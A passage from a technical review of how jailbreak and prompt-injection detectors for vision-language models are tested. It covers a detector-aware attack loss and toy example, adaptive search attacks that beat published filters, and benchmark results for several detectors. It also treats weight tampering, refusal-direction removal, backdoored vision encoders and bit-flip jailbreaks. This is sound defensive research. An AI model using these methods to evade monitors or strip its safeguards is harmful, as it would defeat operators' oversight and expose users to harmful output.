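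This history is good evidence that developers overestimate their own defences, but weaker evidence about VLM detectors in particular. The attacks on classifiers only had to change a label, while a jailbreak has to produce a useful harmful answer, which may be harder to do without looking suspicious. But someone jailbreaking a chatbot for private use doesn't have to keep their changes to the input small, as the classifier attacks did.

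### The detector-aware loss

An attacker who has the gradients of both the model and the detector can put the two aims into one loss:

J(x) = L(θ, x, y) + λ · max(0, s(x) − τ + m)

L is the jailbreak loss defined earlier, s(x) is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. The margin m makes the penalty start slightly below the threshold, and λ sets how much evading the detector counts relative to producing the target. The attacker runs PGD as usual, with J in place of L.

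The penalty is zero for any score below τ − m. Lowering the score further doesn't help an input that the detector already passes, so the attack can optimize only for the jailbreak. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this form against a detector that measured how typical an image was. Their penalty became zero once an image was more typical than half of the training images. They first optimized the image to fool the classifier, then added the penalty to evade the detector.

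λ can be hard to choose. If it is too small, the attack produces jailbreaks that the detector flags, and if it is too large, the attack may converge on harmless inputs. The problem is worse when one term varies by several orders of magnitude during the attack, because no single value of λ works throughout. Tramèr and colleagues avoided λ in their attack on the adversarially trained detectors. They optimised against the classifier until it chose the wrong class, and only then against the detector.

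An attack can reach a low value of J and still fail, because the model might begin with the target text and then refuse, or give an answer with nothing harmful in it. The tester still has to run the final inputs through the whole system and count joint successes.

### A toy case

Suppose an input has only two adjustable features, u and v, both starting at zero. The jailbreak works when 2u + v is at least 3, and the detector flags any input where u is at least 1.

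An attacker who ignores the detector takes the shortest route to a jailbreak, which ends at (1.2, 0.6) and has length √(1.2² + 0.6²), or about 1.34. The detector flags this attack because u is 1.2. If a tester ran only this attack, the detector would appear perfect.

The detector-aware loss for this problem, with a margin of 0.1, is

J(u, v) = max(0, 3 − 2u − v) + λ · max(0, u − 0.9)

The nearest point where J is zero is (0.9, 1.2). It satisfies the jailbreak condition exactly, since 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3, and the detector doesn't flag it. The attacker has to move a distance of 1.5 to reach it, about 12% farther than without evading the detector.

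Now suppose that the attacker can move no further than 1.4. To avoid a flag, u must be below 1, and a jailbreak then needs v to be at least 3 − 2u. The squared length of the move is at least

u² + (3 − 2u)² = 5u² − 12u + 9

This falls towards 2 as u rises towards 1. Every unflagged jailbreak is therefore longer than √2 (about 1.414), so none exists within a budget of 1.4.

With that budget, the weight λ only determines how the attack fails. If λ is 0.5, the best point is about (1.02, 0.96), which is a jailbreak that the detector flags. If λ is 2, the best point is about (0.9, 1.07), which the detector passes, but 2u + v is only 2.87, too low for a jailbreak. Reporting the best jailbreak rate and the best evasion rate separately would show two successes, although the joint success rate is zero.

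The detector's protection here depends on the limit of 1.4, and a user who can change an image freely has no such limit. To stop that user, the detector would have to flag every possible jailbreak. In the toy case, it could do so by also flagging any input with v of at least 1, because 2u + v can't reach 3 when both features are below 1. This would cause more false alarms if benign inputs often have a high v.

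The toy case is also easier to analyse than any real system because its conditions are linear, so algebra can show when no unflagged jailbreak exists. With a real model and detector, a tester usually knows only that a particular attack failed to find one.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to language models. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

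The study covers attackers who have the model's gradients, who see its output scores, or who see only its final output. All of them can use a lot of computation and can tailor their attacks to the defence.

All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and using them to make new proposals. The study covers four families:

- Gradient attacks use GCG to choose which tokens to swap.
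- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model gets five tries in each session, seeing the response and a score after each one, and the researchers ran 32 sessions for each sample.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the attack stops after 800 queries.
- Human attackers write and revise their own prompts.

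The defences Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add protective wording or markers to the prompt. Automated attacks on them succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, and automated attacks on these succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Results also depended on the model, and with GPT-5 Mini the search attack beat Spotlighting only 47% of the time.

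The other six defences flag suspicious inputs or behaviour, so they are the ones that bear on detectors. Four are filters that look for prompt injections in text. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The search attack received the detector's score and its decision after each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

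| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

The fixed attack never got past PIGuard, but the search attack did on 71% of tasks. GPT-5 Mini shows even more clearly what a fixed test can miss. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no detector, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

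PIGuard stopped some attacks that would otherwise have worked, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers but shouldn't be the only protection. All four filters were tested on text, so the results don't directly show how well detectors work on images.

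The last two defences depend on a secret, which makes them a good test of Kerckhoffs's principle. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and flags the input if the agent takes any of the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its full design. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but most attacks succeeded without the secret.

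To test human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that could be compared with the search attack, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Because this compares many people's attempts with a single run of a program, individual results are also useful: the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

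The contest organisers did not tell participants whether there were any defences, or which ones. The contest is therefore evidence that people can adapt to what they see, but it provides little evidence about the value of knowing the detector. The study also provides little evidence about the value of gradients, since the researchers ran a gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, where reinforcement learning did slightly better (98% versus 96%). The study gives strong support for using attacks that adapt to the defence, but much weaker support for giving the attacker the detector's weights.

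### Whether such attackers are realistic

Many people who try to jailbreak a commercial chatbot will never see its detector. Xu and colleagues found that most of the jailbreak methods in their survey need only ordinary queries, not gradients or inside access. A test that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the detector may therefore measure a threat that few operators face.

One reply is that many detectors are public. Of the four filters in the table, only Model Armor is proprietary. An attacker who suspects that an operator uses one of the others can download it and practise without triggering flags on the operator's system. Adjusting the threshold or retraining the detector makes this harder, though the public version may still be a good guide.

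An attacker may also be able to build a similar detector. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two copies of a detector on separate halves of the data, then using full access to one copy to craft attacks on the other. For the detector that read the classifier's inner layers, 84% of the adversarial examples also fooled the unseen copy. Allowing more distortion raised this to 98%. The attacker had the classifier, knew how the defender had trained the detector and had similar data, which is a lot to know about a commercial system. These results don't show how well such attacks transfer between VLMs.

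An attacker would need less inside knowledge to copy the detector by querying it. The attacker would send many inputs, record which ones the system blocked, and train a substitute detector to predict the result. This is easier if the system returns a score or shows that the detector caused the block, and harder if a block looks the same as an ordinary refusal or the operator closes accounts that trigger many flags.

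An employee or an intruder could also steal the detector's weights, and the operator might not find out. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but a detector may be in use for years, and a single theft is enough to compromise it. Supporters of white-box testing want to know in advance how much protection would remain.

One argument for testing against attackers with full access doesn't depend on how common they are. Someone with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a detector that withstood the best possible attack with full access would withstand outsiders too. But testers can only run the best attack they can find, so Tramèr and colleagues recommend also trying attacks that don't rely on the defence's gradients. One of the thirteen defences they tested deliberately made its gradients useless, and its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues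 estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes and reduced that accuracy to 0.16%.

If an attacker with full access defeats a detector, the operator learns that a weakness exists, but not how many queries an outsider would need to find it or how many flags the search would trigger.

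## The case for attackers who can only send inputs

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a hosted model usually has the same access as any other customer. They can upload a picture, type a request and read the reply. They can't compute gradients through a model they don't have, and they may not know there is a detector. Supporters of black-box testing argue that tests should give the attacker only this access, because the results will then be closer to how the detector performs in deployment.

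Attackers also reuse jailbreaks that already work, since copying one from a paper or a forum takes almost no skill and less time than inventing one. A detector that catches published attacks makes attackers work harder, even if an expert could still get past it. Only operators can see what share of real attacks are copies, so outsiders can't easily check how much this protection helps.

A detector must also avoid flagging ordinary users' harmless inputs. If it flags most medical scans because its training data contained none, a hospital will soon turn it off, and its resistance to the strongest possible attack will no longer matter. Testers who measure only worst-case attacks would miss this problem.

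Even *The Attacker Moves Second* partly supports this view, because Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and relied mostly on attacks that need no gradients from the target. This support is weaker for VLMs, since gradient attacks on images work well.

An attacker without gradients can still adapt by sending an input, observing the result and using it to choose the next one. An adaptive black-box test uses this kind of attacker. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks and counts how many the detector flags. The arguments above support both kinds of test, but almost all published results for multimodal detectors come from static ones.

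### Comparing answers and measuring pixels

JailGuard, one of the oldest of these detectors, compares a VLM's answers to several altered copies of an input and flags the input if the answers differ too much in meaning. *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes 18 ways of altering the text or image. Sixteen make random changes, and the other two target parts of the input based on their meaning. By default, the detector combines several of these methods.

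*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that JailGuard had an AUROC of 0.44 on Qwen2.5-VL, slightly worse than guessing. In some attacks, every altered copy of the prompt jailbroke Qwen, so the answers agreed and JailGuard missed the attack. The answers also agreed when Qwen refused every copy, and the test counted these attacks as misses too, although the user would have received nothing harmful. A joint success rate would have separated the two cases. JailGuard also rotates pictures, which changed Qwen's answers to harmless questions about photographs and caused false alarms.

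*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a VLM. It reduces each image to 51 numbers and gives them to a small classifier. Nine describe how the image's energy is spread between coarse and fine detail, 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, two cover edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. The idea is that an optimised image contains small irregularities that ordinary photographs lack.

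Yang and colleagues tested this on image jailbreaks made with Qi and colleagues' method, using 500 clean and 500 attacked images for each perturbation limit. Accuracy was 86.8% at a limit of 16 levels out of 255, 92.4% at 32, 94.8% at 64 and 98.2% with no limit, so the attacks that changed the image least were the hardest to catch. FeatureLens also ignores the text of the request, and its features would probably help little against an image that contains a harmful request in clean print.

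### Learning what harmless inputs look like

Collecting examples of every attack is impossible, so some researchers train detectors mainly on harmless inputs. JailDAM, by Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, starts with a list of unsafe concepts. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of content policies and asked for 40 concepts in each category, such as "data breaches" and "phishing attempts" for privacy violations. JailDAM uses CLIP to turn the concepts and each new input into vectors, and then calculates how strongly the input matches each concept:

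Z = softmax(E(S) · Pᵀ / √d)

E(S) is the vector for the text or image, P is the stored concepts, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the matches into positive numbers that add up to 1. JailDAM joins the results for text and image and passes them to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues train the autoencoder only on harmless inputs, so it should reconstruct the matches from harmless inputs well and those from attacks badly. The detector uses the reconstruction error as its score.

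While it runs, JailDAM also replaces rarely used concepts with new ones derived from incoming requests. Nian and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.955 on three collections of jailbreaks, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K. The harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images. In a separate comparison, turning off the concept updates reduced the AUROC on FigStep from 0.945 to 0.838.

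SelfGuard also starts from harmless inputs, but it adds artificial attacks. Jing and colleagues alter ordinary pairs of images and questions in three ways:

- They break the link between picture and text, for instance by swapping in a question about another picture.
- They insert a harmful concept into both.
- They add misleading instructions or formatting to the question.

SelfGuard learns a separate score for each kind of change and adds the scores using learned weights. Its AUROC was 0.975 on the same three collections. A single score used alone reached only 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the score and the collection.

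However, these benchmarks may be too easy. Hua and colleagues measured how far each input's hidden states in the middle of LLaVA were from those of 414 harmless MM-Vet examples. This detector used no malicious training data and had no neural network of its own, but its AUROC was 0.994. Harmless and malicious inputs form clearly separate groups in LLaVA's hidden states, perhaps partly because they come from different datasets. A detector can therefore score well by recognising which dataset an input came from.

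### Looking for signs of refusal

HiddenDetect relies on the model's own tendency to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected 20 tokens that tend to accompany refusals and warnings, including "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". The refusal vector r has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for each of these 20 and a 0 for the rest. HiddenDetect takes the hidden state at the last input position in each layer and converts it into scores for every token, as the model itself does after the last layer. It then computes

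Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

where hₗ is the list of token scores at layer l. A high value means that the layer is leaning towards words of refusal, even if the model will end up complying.

To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues compared six harmful prompts with six harmless ones and looked for the range of layers where the two groups' scores differed most. In a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, this was layers 16 to 29. The detector adds up the refusal signal over the chosen range. They also found that this signal peaks later for jailbreaks that use images than for direct requests, and that attacks succeed more often when the peak is late.

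Their AUROC on MM-SafetyBench was 0.997. When Nian and colleagues ran HiddenDetect with the same version of LLaVA, and also paired MM-SafetyBench with MM-Vet, they got 0.827. Different samples or settings could explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the improvements reported for new detectors over old ones.

### Distance to benign and malicious examples

Hua and colleagues' own method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), compares an input with both harmless and malicious examples. It takes the hidden state at the last input position in one middle layer and uses a small trained network to reduce it from about 4,096 numbers to 256. Hua and colleagues train this network to keep examples from the same dataset close together and to push harmless and malicious examples apart.

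RCS has two versions. KCD, which uses nearest neighbours, computes

s(x) = ‖z − z_benign‖ − ‖z − z_malicious‖

where z is the shortened vector for input x, scaled to length 1. The vector z_benign is its 50th-nearest neighbour among the harmless examples, and z_malicious is its 50th-nearest among the malicious ones. A high score means that the input lies closer to known attacks than to known harmless inputs.

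Suppose an X-ray lies 1.2 from the harmless examples and 1.3 from the malicious ones. A detector that uses only harmless examples might flag it for being that far from them. KCD gives it a score of 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, which suggests that it is unusual but no more like an attack than like an ordinary request. An input 0.9 from the harmless examples and 0.4 from the malicious ones would score 0.5, even though it is closer to the harmless examples than the X-ray is.

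The other version, MCD, treats each training dataset as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a shape Σ. It measures distance as

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

so a step in a direction in which the cloud is wide counts for less than one in which it is narrow. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless cloud minus the distance to the nearest malicious one.

Hua and colleagues justify both scores with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, the best possible test for a given false-positive rate uses the ratio of an input's likelihood under the malicious distribution to its likelihood under the benign one. The RCS scores approximate this ratio. But the lemma applies to two fixed distributions. An attacker who learns what the detector flags will start sending different inputs, which changes the malicious distribution, and a detector that was close to optimal may then perform poorly.

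SALLIE also uses nearest neighbours in the hidden states, but it averages over several layers instead of choosing one. Azov and colleagues trained it on about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, far more than the 1,000 of each that Hua and colleagues used for RCS.

### How RCS performed

Hua and colleagues built a harder test than the earlier ones, with 1,000 harmless and 900 malicious inputs. They trained the detector on two of the three attack types in JailbreakV-28K: text jailbreaks carried over from language models, and images related to the request. They kept the third type, FigStep-style images of text, for the test. The rest of the test data also came from sources the detector had not trained on.

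The held-out type supplied 150 of the malicious inputs. Another 350 were text prompts from the FigStep dataset, 200 were harmful prompts from XSTest, and 200 used existing gradient-made images from Qi and colleagues. These were the results on LLaVA, with averages over 20 training runs for the two versions of RCS:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks flagged (TPR) | Harmless inputs flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
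| GradSafe | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% |
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| RCS (KCD, layer 16) | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| RCS (MCD, layer 16) | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The RCS results are clearly the best in the table and are good evidence that the method works on attacks from unfamiliar sources. The AUROC of 0.986 covers all 900 attacks together, so it doesn't measure how well MCD did on the held-out type alone.

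MCD's false-positive rate would be too high for most uses. If one input in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The rate also varied between training runs and was 2.8% in the best run. Hua and colleagues think more training data would reduce this variation.

They also suggest choosing a threshold that keeps the FPR below 1%, and expect the detector to catch most attacks at that threshold because its AUROC is high. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, as Tehabsim and colleagues' results for text detectors showed. Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new data. Azov and colleagues compared KCD with SALLIE on Phi-3.5, a small VLM from Microsoft. They calibrated both with the same procedure, aiming for an FPR below 0.1% on validation data. On new text inputs, KCD's FPR was 32% and SALLIE's was 0.5%.

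Part of RCS's advantage comes from training on malicious examples. Hua and colleagues added a second autoencoder to JailDAM, trained it on attacks, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. This raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 with the same CLIP features. A detector can therefore do fairly well without access to the VLM's hidden states, though RCS did better with them.

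Attacks spread over several messages were much harder to catch. Hua and colleagues tested SafeMTData, a set of conversations that begin innocently and become more harmful. Accuracy on these conversations was 11.2% before any were added to the training data. Adding 5 to 10 examples raised it sharply, while performance on the original test stayed about the same.

The improvement supports the argument that known attacks are worth catching, because an operator who finds a new kind of attack could update the detector with a handful of examples. Hua and colleagues argue that a handful is enough because similar attacks vary in only a few directions once RCS has shortened their vectors. But the operator first has to notice the attack, and until then most attempts may get through. The extra examples came from the same dataset as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help against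 an attacker who changed tactics after the update.

### Unfamiliar but harmless requests

Hua and colleagues tested JailDAM for false alarms by adding two kinds of harmless input it had not been trained on: questions about medical images and text-only instructions. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71, and its precision from 95% to 57%. Precision fell partly because the second test contained more harmless inputs, but their number alone doesn't affect AUROC.

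JailDAM went wrong because it treats higher reconstruction error as more suspicious, and its autoencoder produced slightly higher errors, on average, for ordinary medical questions than for jailbreaks. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions.

Jing and colleagues also tried several other kinds of harmless input. They took questions from MM-Vet and made some of them longer, more complex or more like a template. In three more sets, they loosened the connection between picture and question, added alarming words or asked the model to play a role. The table shows the share of each kind that the detectors flagged.

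| Detector | Long, complex or templated | Picture and text loosely related | Alarming words | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 34.9% | 30.3% | 81.7% | 33.9% |
| HiddenDetect (7B) | 29.8% | 5.0% | 44.5% | 11.5% |
| SelfGuard | 20.2% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 6.9% |

SelfGuard did best throughout, though its developers designed the test. It still flagged nearly one in five harmless questions that contained alarming words. It would presumably also flag some questions from nurses asking about overdoses or novelists writing about murder.

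In another experiment, Jing and colleagues kept the attacks the same and changed only the harmless inputs. The attacks were FigStep images with varied fonts, sizes and colours, some of them partly covered. When the harmless inputs were ordinary MM-Vet questions, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.81 and JailDAM 0.83. They then replaced these with harmless XSTest questions, written into images in the same style as the attacks. JailDAM's AUROC fell to 0.54 and HiddenDetect's to 0.17, while SelfGuard's stayed at 0.998.

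An AUROC of 0.17 means HiddenDetect usually gave the harmless images higher scores than the attacks. This may be because XSTest's harmless questions often contain words that sound dangerous. A tester who used only MM-Vet would have concluded that HiddenDetect recognised harmful requests in images fairly well.

### Gradient-made images in static tests

Several of these detectors have good results on images made with gradients. Jing and colleagues ran PGD attacks with three perturbation limits and with no limit. SelfGuard's AUROC was at least 0.96 in every case, HiddenDetect's was about 0.98, and JailDAM's was between 0.79 and 0.89. RCS's test included 200 inputs with such images, and FeatureLens's test of image jailbreaks used only these.

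None of these images was optimised against the detector. The attacks used gradients to make the VLM more likely to produce harmful text. Their loss had no term for the detector's score, so it did not penalise any unusual textures or hidden states that the detector could use. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker with gradients from both the model and the detector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and leave attacks that optimise the image and text against SelfGuard to future work.

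Static tests can still reveal large blind spots. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe on five attacks against LLaVA. Its AUROC was 1.00 on MML, which hides the request with a kind of encryption across text and image, and 0.77 on Qi and colleagues' images. On an attack called UMK it was 0.06, which means harmless inputs nearly always scored higher than attacks. The paper's own detector scored at least 0.9997 on all five. An attacker who knew about this weakness in GradSafe would need only UMK, so the average AUROC of 0.73 would not show how often they succeeded.

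SALLIE's image test was narrower because all its visual jailbreaks came from FigStep and so contained written requests. When Azov and colleagues adjusted only the threshold for Phi-3.5, SALLIE had no false positives on images and an F1 score (which combines precision and the detection rate) of 0.99 out of 1. This is strong evidence that SALLIE recognises FigStep attacks, but it doesn't show how SALLIE would handle an optimised photograph.

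### Attackers who learn from replies

An attacker can learn a little about what the detector flags from each attempt, even a blocked one. If a request written in large red letters fails, they can try small grey letters, split the request between two images, or spread it over several messages. SafeMTData's attacks take several messages, but it doesn't test this kind of adaptation because its conversations were fixed in advance.

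Attackers can succeed much more often by learning from replies. PIGuard stopped Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack every time but usually failed against their search. However, the search had access to the detector's score. An attacker using a hosted system would probably learn only that something had blocked the request, and might need many more queries.

An operator can also fight back by closing accounts. Let j be the chance that an attempt produces a harmful answer without a flag, and f the chance that the detector flags it. If the operator closes an account after m flags, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is

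P = 1 − (f / (f + j))ᵐ

The formula leaves out attempts that neither succeed nor trigger a flag, because they only take up the attacker's time. With j at 1%, f at 50% and a limit of five flags, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed.

The protection depends on how many accounts the attacker can open and how much the attacker can learn from each attempt, and a static test can't measure either. An attacker who opens 100 accounts would almost certainly succeed with at least one of them. If the attacker learns enough to reduce f to 10% and raise j to 5%, the chance of success with a single account rises to 87%. The report of an adaptive test should therefore state what the attacker could observe after each attempt.

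Another weakness to test for is that JailDAM updates its list of unsafe concepts using incoming requests, so an attacker who can only send inputs might be able to push useful concepts out of the list. Nian and colleagues showed that the updates help on benchmark inputs, but an attacker would choose inputs that make the updates weaken detection.

### Detectors in commercial use

A company that hosts its own model can read the hidden states while outsiders can't, so methods such as RCS and SALLIE suit it well. Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini uses a similar approach. Companies can also use a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers. A guard model is easier to add to an existing system, but Hua and colleagues point out that it takes extra memory and time, especially if it reasons before deciding. Some guard models check an answer as the VLM writes it and can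 stop it partway.

Guard models for images have had mixed results. Nian and colleagues tested two sizes of LlavaGuard, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether images are safe. The 7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.76 and the 13-billion-parameter version only 0.38, possibly because they use different language models. A general model doesn't necessarily do better. Azov and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, to classify their image inputs without giving it examples, and its F1 score was 0.54.

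Cunningham and colleagues describe human testing at Anthropic that is closer to an adaptive black-box test than anything in the academic work on multimodal detectors, because the testers could change their approach as they went. An operator can use the number of vulnerabilities found per query to estimate how much work a determined outsider would need to find one, although the figures are not specific to images.

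MCD's false-positive rate on LLaVA was about 300 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. The comparison is unfair to MCD because the harmless inputs in its test were deliberately difficult. Even so, a company would have to raise MCD's threshold a lot before using it on ordinary traffic. Anyone testing MCD against real attackers should use that higher threshold, because attackers would face it.

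## The case that full access favours changing the model

The attackers discussed so far change only the input. Someone with write access could instead change the weights that the operator deploys, which raises an objection to testing detectors against attackers with full access. Such attackers may find it easier to stop the model from refusing than to find inputs that get past both the model and the detector. If so, an evasion test would measure an attack that few of them would choose.

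### The steps of the argument

Evasion has to satisfy the model and the detector at once. For each harmful request, the attacker needs an input x that still conveys the request and for which

H(x, θ) = 1 and s(x, θ) < τ

H is 1 if the model with weights θ gives a harmful answer, s is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. An input that meets one condition may fail the other. In the earlier toy case, a jailbreak needed 2u + v ≥ 3, and the detector flagged any input with u ≥ 1.

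An attacker with write access can change θ instead. Suppose they modify the toy model so that it complies whenever 2u + v is at least 0. The original request at (0, 0) now works unchanged, and the detector doesn't flag it because u is 0. The attacker no longer has to distort the request to overcome a refusal, so there is no distortion to detect.

The toy case favours this attacker because its detector passes the original request. Real detectors often flag plain harmful requests. LoD, the detector in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, learned to recognise harm from such requests, without any jailbreaks in its training data. On unmodified VLMs, its classifiers generally rated plain harmful requests as more likely to be unsafe than jailbreaks. If removing the model's refusals did not change those ratings, an attacker who removed them and then asked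 plainly would be easier to catch than one who used a jailbreak.

One change to the model serves many requests. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which studies attacks through the fine-tuning services that companies offer for closed models, describes attackers with different harmful aims who all want a model with no guardrails that will help with any request. An attacker who instead optimises a text suffix for one request may have to start again for the next. The difference is smaller for images, since Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised a single image that worked across many harmful prompts.

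A model that answered every harmful request would soon attract attention. An attacker can avoid this by planting a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present. The attacker in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests that lack the trigger and to remain as useful as before on ordinary tasks. The attacker also wants the backdoor to survive any further safety training by the operator, who can examine the model but knows neither the trigger nor the data used to plant the backdoor.

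Write access can't make an attacker worse off, because they could always leave the weights alone. The best attack with write access therefore succeeds at least as often as the best attack that only crafts inputs. But the best attack may not involve changing the model, and even if it does, it may still require evasion. Someone who removes the refusals might still have to disguise each request from the detector, though this is easier than crafting inputs that get past both the refusals and the detector.

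### An inference from threat models

This argument is inferred from what researchers assume about attackers, and nobody appears to have published it in full. The closest published statement concerns text-only models. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) rank white-box attacks by how deeply they intervene, from optimising prompts, to steering the choice of output tokens, to overwriting the model's behaviour by fine-tuning. They call the effects of fine-tuning "deeper and more durable" than those of changing the prompt. They don't claim that attackers would prefer fine-tuning, and they note that it requires access to the parameters and the means to retrain.

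Other researchers exclude changes to the model from their tests. Derya and Sunar describe their threat model as "the worst case for a deployed LLM defense". Their attacker knows the model's weights and every stored value in the detector, but can't modify the weights or the examples used to calibrate the detector. Xu and colleagues rule out fine-tuning because they want to study jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour. These are reasonable ways to define a test, but Derya and Sunar's "worst case" covers only attackers who can read the model and detector without changing either.

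The papers on multimodal detectors contain little about altered weights. Hua and colleagues list backdoors and hardware faults among known jailbreak methods in their review of earlier work, but they test only attacks that use crafted inputs. Jiang and colleagues mention, as a limitation of HiddenDetect, that inputs might evade it by exploiting subtle boundaries in the model's hidden states.

The argument may appeal partly because "white-box" is used loosely. Mao and colleagues, who classify attacks by access, use it to cover modifying weights as well as using gradients. An attacker who can do both may seem to have little reason to bother with gradients. But the argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can only read the weights.

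### Ways of changing a model

The simplest change is fine-tuning the model to remove refusals, after which it complies with harmful requests in general, without a trigger. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The researchers did not see the weights, and the fine-tuning changed only their own customised copy of the model.

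Attackers can also edit the weights directly, and a single edit may work for many harmful requests, though not all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the hidden states largely controlled whether the model refused. Editing the weights to remove this direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful answers to about 80% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation), but to only about 23% with its default one.

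A backdoor in the language model leaves ordinary refusals in place and removes them when the trigger appears. In a VLM, the attacker can also put the backdoor in the vision encoder. Images with the trigger then produce visual features the attacker chose. The language model's weights are unchanged, so an operator who examined only the language model would find nothing. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that such a backdoor made VLMs misperceive images with a success rate above 99%, but the attack did not try to elicit harmful answers. Because developers build many VLMs on the same few public encoders, one altered encoder could affect several models.

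Hardware faults can change weights too. Flipping a bit in memory alters a parameter of the running model but leaves the stored file unchanged. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) jailbroke language models with billions of parameters using fewer than 25 chosen bit flips, and in some cases as few as five. The models then answered unaltered harmful requests. The effect resembles that of fine-tuning, although the attacker changes only a tiny fraction of the parameters.

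### Tampering as a test

Testers can alter a model to find out how robust it is, even if they don't expect a real attacker to do the same. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had undergone treatments meant to remove harmful capabilities. They compared five attacks that craft inputs with six that tamper with the model's weights or hidden states.

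Success rates for tampering helped predict the success of input attacks left out of the comparison. The estimates were usually cautious, in that tampering revealed at least as much harmful capability as those attacks did. The researchers also found that up to 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A tester using only prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

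These results support using tampering to test a model's own safety training. They are weaker evidence that attackers would choose it, because the experiments gave every attacker the necessary access and did not cover how a real attacker would get it. The study also had no detector. A high success rate for tampering shows that the model can still produce harmful output, but the joint success rate also depends on whether a detector would flag the request or the answer.

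To measure that, a tester would alter the VLM, leave the detector as the operator had calibrated it, and count the harmful answers that go unflagged. For a backdoor, the tester would need harmful requests with and without the trigger, and benign inputs to check whether the false-positive rate had changed. Hua and colleagues did not run such a test, and the tests of LoD used three unmodified VLMs.

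### Why a hidden-state detector may misread an altered model

A detector that reads hidden states depends on measurements from one particular model. LoD has a linear classifier for each layer, which estimates the probability that the VLM regards the input as unsafe:

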